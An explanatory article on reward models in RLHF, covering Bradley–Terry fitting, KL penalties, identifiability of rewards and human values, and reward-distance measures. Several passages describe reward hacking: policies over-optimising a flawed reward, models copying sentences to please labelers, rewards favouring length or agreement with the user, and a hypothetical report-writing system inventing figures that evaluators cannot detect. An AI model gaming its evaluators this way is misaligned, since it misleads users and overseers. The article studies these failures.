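# Identifying a Reward Model and Identifying Human Values When the Features Lose Information

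## Reward models, their features and the values they stand in for

A reward model is a learned function that scores something an AI system has done, usually a piece of text it has written. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as whether an answer is helpful or a refusal was justified. People judge a sample of answers, and a training program fits the reward model to their judgements. The reward model then scores the millions of answers that training produces, which are too many for people to read.

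The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A team at OpenAI applied it to a large pretrained language model in 2019 (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*), and in 2022 the company used it to build InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, discusses it alongside a newer method in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Reward models matter most for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

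The score stands in for intended values, meaning what the people concerned want the system to bring about, judged over the complete outcome and not only the part an evaluator saw.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT in three steps. They started from GPT-3, a model that continues text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine answers, and fitted the reward model to them. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than people scored the answers, and a reinforcement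 learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its responses, so this step trains a policy on the reward. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

Ziegler and colleagues report two reasons to ask people for comparisons instead of numerical scores. People found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores would have been.

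To turn comparisons into a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and one item beats another with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′, given prompt x, becomes

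P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long article, and the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. Since σ(2.0 − 1.0) is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. Training minimises the average loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice made by the labeler (the person who supplies the judgement). Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B. If 90 in 100 labelers choose A, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are ln 9, or about 2.2, apart, so training widens the gap towards that figure.

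Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction as 2 and 1, so comparisons never determine a reward's zero point. Two rewards that differ only by a constant are the simplest case of different rewards being equivalent for their purpose.

The formula follows if each person has a fixed utility for every response and random noise of a certain shape affects each choice (Dong, Yu and Poupart, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026). When one reward function has to serve a whole pool of people, the formula treats disagreement among them as noise too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. That is roughly as well as one labeler predicts another, and much higher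 accuracy would be hard to achieve. But the accuracy would be the same if all the labelers had overlooked the same thing.

### A score head on features

Most reward models are converted language models. A language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and then turns that state into probabilities for the next word. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, the one that produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. In the usual design, according to Lambert, a small linear layer takes the internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a weighted sum. In symbols,

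r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)),

where φ, the representation, maps a prompt and a response to features, and g, the score head, maps the features to a reward.

The function g receives only the output of φ, so two responses with the same features get the same reward, whatever g is and however many comparisons were used to fit it. The difference in reward is then zero, and the Bradley–Terry prediction is σ(0), an even chance. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two responses differ only in the second of two yes-or-no features, and two thirds of people prefer one of them. If the representation keeps only the first feature, every reward built on it predicts a half. More data does not help, because the reward model cannot represent the difference between the two responses.

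In a large language model the features consist of thousands of numbers, and different texts presumably rarely have identical features. The practical problem is texts with nearly identical features. Two such responses get similar scores unless the head puts a heavy weight on the small difference between them, and fitting is unlikely to produce that weight unless some of the training comparisons depended on the difference. The head can also discard information that φ kept by giving it no weight. Refitting the head on better comparisons can fix this, but recovering a distinction that φ itself has dropped requires a different φ.

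Most of what φ contains comes from the language model's earlier training on ordinary text, rather than from the human judgements. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models, and therefore on different features, while controlling the source and quantity of the preference data. The resulting rewards still differed systematically in the values they favoured, and these differences matched ones already present in the base models.

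### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise the score would move wherever the score is highest, including towards responses unlike anything the labelers compared. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the distance from a reference policy π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

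KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y produced by the policy π. It is zero when π and the reference policy π_ref agree, and it grows when π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref.

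Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty on moving away from the reference policy. One was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since people had compared samples from the original model. Another, in their experiments on style, was to keep the text coherent and on topic. People plainly valued these qualities, but the reward did not cover them because the labelers judged only style.

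The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high reward. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Suppose the reference policy writes the two earlier summaries, with scores 2 and 1, equally often. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes A 73% of the time, counting only these two. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost always writes A, even though the one-point difference in score predicted that 27 people in 100 would prefer the other summary. If two responses have identical features, their reward terms cancel, and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them for any β.

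Use of the KL penalty varies a good deal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, set the coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward, and the team suspected that it might be unnecessary. Lambert describes a KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026. In the related field of training on checkable answers, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some recent methods drop the penalty to allow larger changes, while other researchers find that a well-designed one improves both performance and stability.

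Either way, the penalty doesn't change the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that it only restricts how far a policy can optimise the same imperfect stand-in, and that it also suppresses some real improvement. That seems to describe the penalty accurately. It limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but adds no information about which changes are better beyond what the reference policy already contained.

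### Where errors enter

The procedure forms a chain. Intended values give rise to judgements, the judgements to a reward on features, and the reward to a policy.

Labelers' judgements can fail to reflect human values because labelers can't assess everything that matters. Labelers are usually not the users, so InstructGPT's labelers had to infer from a prompt what its author wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. They had also begun by asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labelers, who would never see any resulting harm, had to speculate too much about how somebody would later use the text.

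Labelers also take shortcuts. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, they had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and some apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. The trained models copied whole sentences, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that a good rating from the same pool of labelers shows that the reward and the policy fit the labelers' evaluations, but not whether those evaluations capture what people care about.

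A reward model fitted to human judgements may go wrong because its features fail to separate cases that people judged differently. The fit can also go wrong with adequate features if some other cue happened to accompany good answers in the data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) collects the familiar examples, including rewards that rise with a response's length, its use of certain keywords, or its agreement with the user's stated opinion.

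Wang and colleagues stress that optimisation changes the responses the policy produces, and so changes where the reward model must extrapolate. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest output. When the OpenAI team did this for one of its summarisation tasks, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained on a reward fitted only to the original model's samples. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy does achieve a higher score, but the higher score no longer reflects progress towards the goal.

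Lambert also lists the recognised sources of error as approximation (the reward model cannot fit the preferences), estimation (it overfits a finite sample) and optimisation (training fails to find the best policy). All three arise later in the chain, and they can all be small even when the judgements themselves omit something. The reward model can fit the judgements, and new labelers working under the same conditions can agree with it, while further comparisons of the same kind repeat the omission.

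### Where the word "identification" comes from

In statistics and econometrics, a quantity is identified if knowing the full distribution of the observable data would leave only one possible value for it. If several values would remain, the quantity is at best partially identified, and more data of the same kind can reduce estimation error but cannot narrow those values to one.

The idea reached reward learning largely through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity remains even with infinite data, for several kinds of data including comparisons. They add that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward function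 compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, someone who only wants a good policy needs only that these reward functions all lead to the same one.

The term "value identification" has a separate origin. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Value identification problem*, a short encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, used it for the task of "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from outcomes without value. The original version, on Arbital, includes a subproblem that closely fits reward models. Developers who want an AI to cure cancer show it healthy patients, but the AI receives a pattern of pixels from a webcam. The examples are consistent with both a goal of producing healthy patients and a goal of producing those pixels, though only the patients matter.

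Yudkowsky's phrase names a goal, and the statistical term supplies a test of whether the evidence is enough to achieve it. Together they raise two questions about any reward model, however well it fits. When is evidence that is enough to recover the judgements behind a reward also enough to determine what the people who made them value? And when it is not enough, can anyone find the difference before a policy acts on it?

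## What it means to identify a reward model

Skalse and colleagues define identification using two functions. One of them, f, maps a reward function R to all the data that R would generate if collection never stopped. When the data are comparisons, f(R) is the probability of each choice between each pair of items. Reward functions with the same f(R) form an equivalence class, and the data identify the class but not a particular member of it.

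Let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The same data can therefore be enough for one use but not another.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put two rewards for a chatbot's replies in the same equivalence class if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A developer could add five points to every answer to a cooking question and take three from every answer to a law question without changing the Bradley–Terry predictions or the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The scores therefore don't show whether a good answer about cooking is worth more than a good answer about law, but training doesn't require that information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons identify differences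 in reward only over the range of responses they cover.

### Potential-based shaping

More ambiguity is possible when a system acts in several steps, each with its own reward. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is a complete run through the states. Its return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on.

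Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the individual rewards without changing which policy is best. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where a run ends. Then replace each reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot starts at a depot with a parcel. It can deliver it directly for a reward of 5, or go to a sorting office first, which earns nothing, and deliver from there for 10. Let γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 2 at the depot, 20 at the office and 0 once the robot has delivered.

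| Step | Reward R | Shaping term | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Depot to office | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Office to customer | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

Under R, direct delivery returns 5 and the route through the office returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R′, they return 3 and 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both returns are lower by 2, the potential of the depot, so the office route is still better by 4. The office's potential has no effect on the total, because the first step adds 0.9 × 20 and the second subtracts 0.9 × 20. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of any trajectory. Yet someone comparing the two rewards step by step would think they described different goals, since R gives 10 for delivering a sorted parcel and R′ gives −10.

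### What each kind of data leaves open

Suppose people watch complete runs and choose between them noisily, following the Bradley–Terry formula with returns in place of scores. They choose the office route with probability σ(4), or about 98%, whether the returns are computed from R or R′. So we cannot distinguish the two rewards using these comparisons.

Comparisons between runs determine the returns up to a constant. If people choose one run over another with probability p, the gap between the two returns is ln(p / (1 − p)). Enough comparisons give every p exactly, and therefore every gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the returns from two rewards differ by the same constant on every complete run, the rewards differ only by shaping, with the same potential at every starting state, and by their values on steps that no run can reach.

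This is enough to determine the optimal policy. A policy's expected return is the average return of the trajectories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting 2 from every trajectory's return lowers every policy's expected return by 2, so the optimal policy stays the same, even when chance affects what happens.

Skalse and colleagues answer the same question for other kinds of data. Their results include redistribution, a change that raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same.

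| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact return of every complete trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards on unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards on impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards on unreachable steps | Yes |
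| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | The same, plus the scale of the reward and possibly more | Not always |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Any shaping; redistribution | Yes |
| The policy of an expert who takes every optimal action and no other | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

Noisy labelers are more informative than perfect ones. A perfect labeler's choices show only which of two runs is better, while a noisy labeler's error rate also shows by how much. This depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not provide this information.

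The results also cover the later uses of a reward. When the goal is to find an optimal policy, the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions optimal, such as multiplying every reward by ten. Some training methods also reward the policy for staying random. Shaping and redistribution don't change the policy these methods produce, but rescaling can. Rescaling can also change the policy when training uses the KL penalty.

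### Three ways for preferences to fall short

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the common assumption that people compare segments of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences over all pairs of segments of a given length always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. The partial return model is not identifiable in three settings.

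Error-free preference labels may not contain enough information to determine the best action. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins r or loses 10 with equal probability. If r is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If r is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should not. An error-free labeler ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss in both cases, so the labels are the same even though the best action differs. Noisy labelers would reveal the difference in principle. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they would pick the safe outcome over the win about 17 times in a million if r is 11 and 123 times in a million if r is 9. No realistic dataset would measure that difference, so a reward can be identifiable in theory but not in practice.

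Partial return also fails in tasks that can end early or late. In a maze, for example, an agent might get a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so no preference changes, whether or not the preferences are noisy. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to exit. Knox and colleagues saw this failure in their experiments, and suggest that it may partly explain why researchers often force all runs to have the same length.

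When segments are a single step long, the preferences between them are the same for every discount factor γ, so they can't be used to identify it. But the best action can depend on γ. In the parcel example, the office route returns 10γ and direct delivery returns 5, so the robot should go through the office only if γ is above 0.5. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models uses segments of length one. Not knowing γ matters little when a reply is the whole task, but more when the reply is one turn in a long conversation.

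These findings don't contradict those of Skalse and colleagues, who assume the discount factor is known and allow fragments of different lengths. In the maze, a comparison between one step and no steps would reveal the added 2.

Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. They prove that preferences of this kind identify the set of optimal policies in all three settings. The model also predicted people's choices in a simple delivery game better than partial return did. It assumes that labelers can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in fields where they lack expertise.

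### When the environment changes

Most of the reassuring results hold for one fixed environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong when the environment changes. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there and the mistake stays hidden. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

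Shaping can cause similar trouble. Suppose a reward model scores the robot's actions without regard to where they lead, so that under R′ taking the office road earns 16 and delivering directly earns 3. Then the office closes, and the road becomes a dead end where the run stops. By the original reward, the road now earns 0 and direct delivery earns 5. By R′ the road still earns 16, so the robot takes it. The robot never receives the penalty of 10 that used to follow and that made the shaped reward harmless. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, from the documentation of a software package, proves more generally that two rewards that fit the same behaviour can imply different policies once the transition probabilities change.

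A reward that takes the destination into account can avoid this. The shaping formula would give −2 for the dead end and 3 for direct delivery, which preserves the original gap of 5. But no run in the old environment ever reached that dead end, so comparing such runs can't determine its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that leave redistribution open, such as expert behaviour. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, one can choose any average values for the actions, and some reward will produce them while fitting the data perfectly. This matters for a system that browses websites or runs programs over many steps, but not for a reply that a reward model scores as a whole, because there are no such dynamics to change.

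Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices over time. Such choices identify a reward only up to a potential, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. One remedy is to observe the same people in several environments, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a luxury. Another is to assume the reward of one action in each state and infer the rest. The econirl page warns that a wrong assumed value will still fit the observed behaviour, so the choices cannot confirm that the value is right.

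All this tells us only whether the ambiguity matters. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask how much loss it could cause. They call the set of all rewards compatible with the data the feasible set, and observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the decision whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest, and reporting that loss as a measure of how uninformative the data are for the task.

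In the demonstration, a simulated person called Alice cares about three objects on a road, and the aim is to estimate how strongly she prefers one policy to another. The true figure is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a feasible set of rewards, for which the figure ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The method gives the midpoint, 0.2, and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. For an arbitrary reward from the set, the bound would be 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers, and the method shows this. However, the algorithm covers only one family of problems, and its guarantee requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, which it may not be if the feedback misrepresents what Alice wants.

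### Four senses of "accurate"

Reports on reward models usually quote ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. This measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow, so a much less accurate model with wider gaps can do better.

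A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, among the pairs where it predicts a 73% preference for one response, people choose that response 73% of the time. Scores of 20 and 10 rank two responses in the same order as scores of 2 and 1, but they predict that people will choose the higher-scoring response 99.995% of the time instead of 73%. Calibration is not enough by itself either. A model that gives every response the same score predicts an even chance for each pair. If the responses in each pair are in random order, this model is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing between responses.

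A reward has the correct scale if the differences between rewards are the right size relative to something else, such as the KL penalty. Comparisons can determine the scale only because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a fixed amount of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the noise varies from response to response. In this model, doubling both the average rewards and the noise levels leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The paper proves that this ambiguity is removed by two anchors, which are probabilities that a single response clears a fixed threshold of quality.

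Even with the noise fixed, the size of a reward gap reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers an email without a typo, while people may be split over medical advice that could do serious harm. The reward gap would then be larger for the emails than for the medical advice.

In the remaining sense, a reward model is identified when it is a small distance from a reference reward. The size of the difference between the two rewards is a poor measure of this distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a thousand makes the difference huge without changing which policies are better. They also point out that two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

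Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to avoid this. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping drops out, because whatever a potential adds to the reward of a step, the average takes away again. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites. R and R′ in the parcel example have distance 0.

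The distance between two rewards depends on the steps chosen to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except at a remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The distance between the two was 0.00005 on the steps of an expert, who almost never goes near that state, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage did badly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the random draws in the standard form include steps unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the model's values for those steps are unreliable.

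STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also removes redistribution. To compare two rewards, one member replaces each with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two results. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, whereas EPIC can give a positive distance between such rewards. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC ignores redistribution, which is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. A STARC distance therefore applies to only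 one environment, while EPIC does not depend on the transition probabilities.

### Same ranking, different policy

The scale of a reward model affects neither distance nor ranking accuracy, but it does affect training with a KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy answers a medical question with a careful answer 10% of the time, a vague one 60% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. Two reward models rank the answers in that order, but the second model's scores are a tenth of the first's. The table applies the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with β = 1.

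| Answer | Reference policy | Scores from model 1 | Policy from model 1 | Scores from model 2 | Policy from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 4 | 54% | 0.4 | 13% |
| Vague | 60% | 2 | 43% | 0.2 | 62% |
| Dangerous | 30% | 0 | 3% | 0 | 25% |

Both models have perfect ranking accuracy, and the EPIC and STARC distances between them are zero, yet the first nearly eliminates the dangerous answer and the second barely reduces it. A calibration check could distinguish them, because the first predicts that 98% of people prefer the careful answer to the dangerous one and the second predicts 60%. A developer could repair the second model by dividing β by ten. But no choice of β would help if the gaps between scores were out of proportion, as with scores of 4, 0.2 and 0, which still give the same ranking.

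### What the reference is

Each of these measures needs something to compare the model with. Ranking accuracy takes the correct order from choices made by people or an AI system, and calibration uses the frequency of those choices. The noise and the anchors that set the scale also come from judgements. EPIC and STARC require a whole reference reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest fitting a substitute to a large set of human data.

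They also suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agrees. Such agreement is good evidence against a fault in one training run or dataset, but much weaker evidence against an omission that all the judgements share. The theorems have the same limit, because they assume that people choose according to the true return. If people don't, a reward model can be accurate in all four senses and still match only the function that produced their judgements, not the true return.

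## What it means to identify values

Values apply to complete outcomes, including the parts no evaluator saw. A definition of value identification therefore has to start with the values and treat evaluators' judgements as evidence about them.

### A definition in three grades

Let a value function V give a number to every complete outcome. Let E(V) be all the judgements that a person with values V would make if collection never stopped. Let D be a set of possible decisions, such as the policies a developer could train, and let B(V) be the decisions in D with the highest expected value according to V. The evidence identifies values for D if

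E(V₁) = E(V₂) always implies B(V₁) = B(V₂).

In words, any two value functions that would have produced the same judgements also have the same best decisions.

The test for values has the same form as the earlier one for rewards. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. Their lemma is about rewards, but it carries over directly to values. If the judgements don't separate two value functions, no reward model fitted to those judgements will separate them, however large the model is.

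The definition can be stricter or looser, depending on what the evidence is for.

| Grade | What must hold for all value functions with the same evidence |
|---|---|
| Exact | They differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor |
| Decision-relevant | They have the same best decisions in D |
| Bounded regret | Some single decision in D loses at most ε by every one of them |

Exact identification settles every decision anyone could face, which is far more than most uses require. For the bounded grade, Skalse and Abate offer a related measure, the diameter of the set of rewards consistent with the data, which is the largest distance between any two rewards in the set. With a STARC distance, a small diameter guarantees a small worst-case regret, but a large diameter may still be harmless for a particular decision.

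### Two people who judge alike

Suppose Ruth and Karim both use an AI system that writes laboratory reports. Anyone can see whether a report is tidy or sloppy, but neither Ruth nor Karim can tell whether the figures in a tidy report come from real tests or the system invented them. Both know that half of the tidy reports contain invented figures. Ruth will act on the figures, while Karim only needs sample pages for a brochure.

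| Complete outcome | Value to Ruth | Value to Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy report, real figures | 10 | 6 |
| Tidy report, invented figures | 2 | 6 |
| Sloppy report, real figures | 4 | 4 |

A tidy report is worth 6 to Ruth on average, and 6 to Karim in every case. Both prefer it to a sloppy one by 2 points, so by the Bradley–Terry formula both choose it 88% of the time. Fitting a reward model to either person's choices would give the same model, which would predict both people's choices perfectly, so reward identification has succeeded.

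Whether value identification has succeeded depends on the decision. The present system is better than one that writes only sloppy reports by both Ruth's and Karim's values. But suppose a new system can either run the tests for every report, which lowers the value by 1 point, or invent all the figures. Testing is then worth 9 points to Ruth and inventing is worth 2, while testing is worth 5 to Karim and inventing is worth 6. The best decision is now different for each of them, even though their judgements are the same. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, but telling Ruth and Karim which figures were invented would, because their judgements would then differ.

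The evidence still identifies the user's values in the looser sense, to within 1 point, even though it doesn't identify the best decision. If the developer knows that the user is either Ruth or Karim, running the tests loses at most 1 point, whereas inventing the figures could lose 7.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) takes a value to be a psychological fact about how a person would judge an outcome on encountering it. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. By that standard, Ruth and Karim have different values even if the difference never shows up in any judgement they make, since Ruth would object if she found out about the invented figures and Karim would not.

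### Values and irrationality

Ruth and Karim's case depends on a hidden fact, but judgements can fail to determine values even when nothing is hidden, because they reflect both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, if p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π perfectly, every reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

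Take a woman who buys a lottery ticket every week.

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to buy tickets |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants not to buy tickets, and always does the opposite of what she wants |
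| 0 for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| More for being richer | Overestimates the chance of winning | She wants money and misjudges the odds |

An assistant that accepted the first explanation would buy her more tickets, and one that accepted the last would explain the odds to her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe pairs like the first three as degenerate.

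Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs a fitting pair needs only a few more instructions to apply p to R and produce π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A program that outputs π also needs only a few more instructions to output any one of the degenerate pairs, so these are hardly more complex than π.

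Simplicity can't even determine the sign of the reward. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p responds to that reward's negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

An observer who cannot rule out either R or −R risks at least half of the largest possible loss, whichever policy they choose. Suppose the best policy under R beats the worst by 100 points. A policy's regret under R is the number of points it scores below the best policy, and its regret under −R is the number it scores above the worst. The two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

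The argument about simplicity has some gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could give the sensible pair the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. They reason that a sensible planner has to include a lot of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. But the sign problem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

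Two accounts of a person's preferences can make the same predictions but call for opposite actions, and an assistant has to act on one of them. This kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that if a rival to general relativity makes exactly the same predictions, we can use either theory.

People infer one another's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these "normative assumptions" did not come from observation alone. They imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and be judging his hand from the cards, or she may want him to win and be judging his hand from his confident manner. Most people could tell which she wants by watching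 her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they already make assumptions about how players pursue their goals.

Reward modelling has a normative assumption built in. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the planner by assuming that people usually choose what is better for them and make random errors that follow a particular distribution. With the planner fixed, people's choices determine a great deal about the reward, but they cannot show that the errors really are random or that people value what they choose. So it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption can do.

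### When the model of the evaluator is slightly wrong

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the paper's setting, parameters θ describe the reward. The learner assumes a model of how a person with parameters θ behaves, then picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely. The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's true behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

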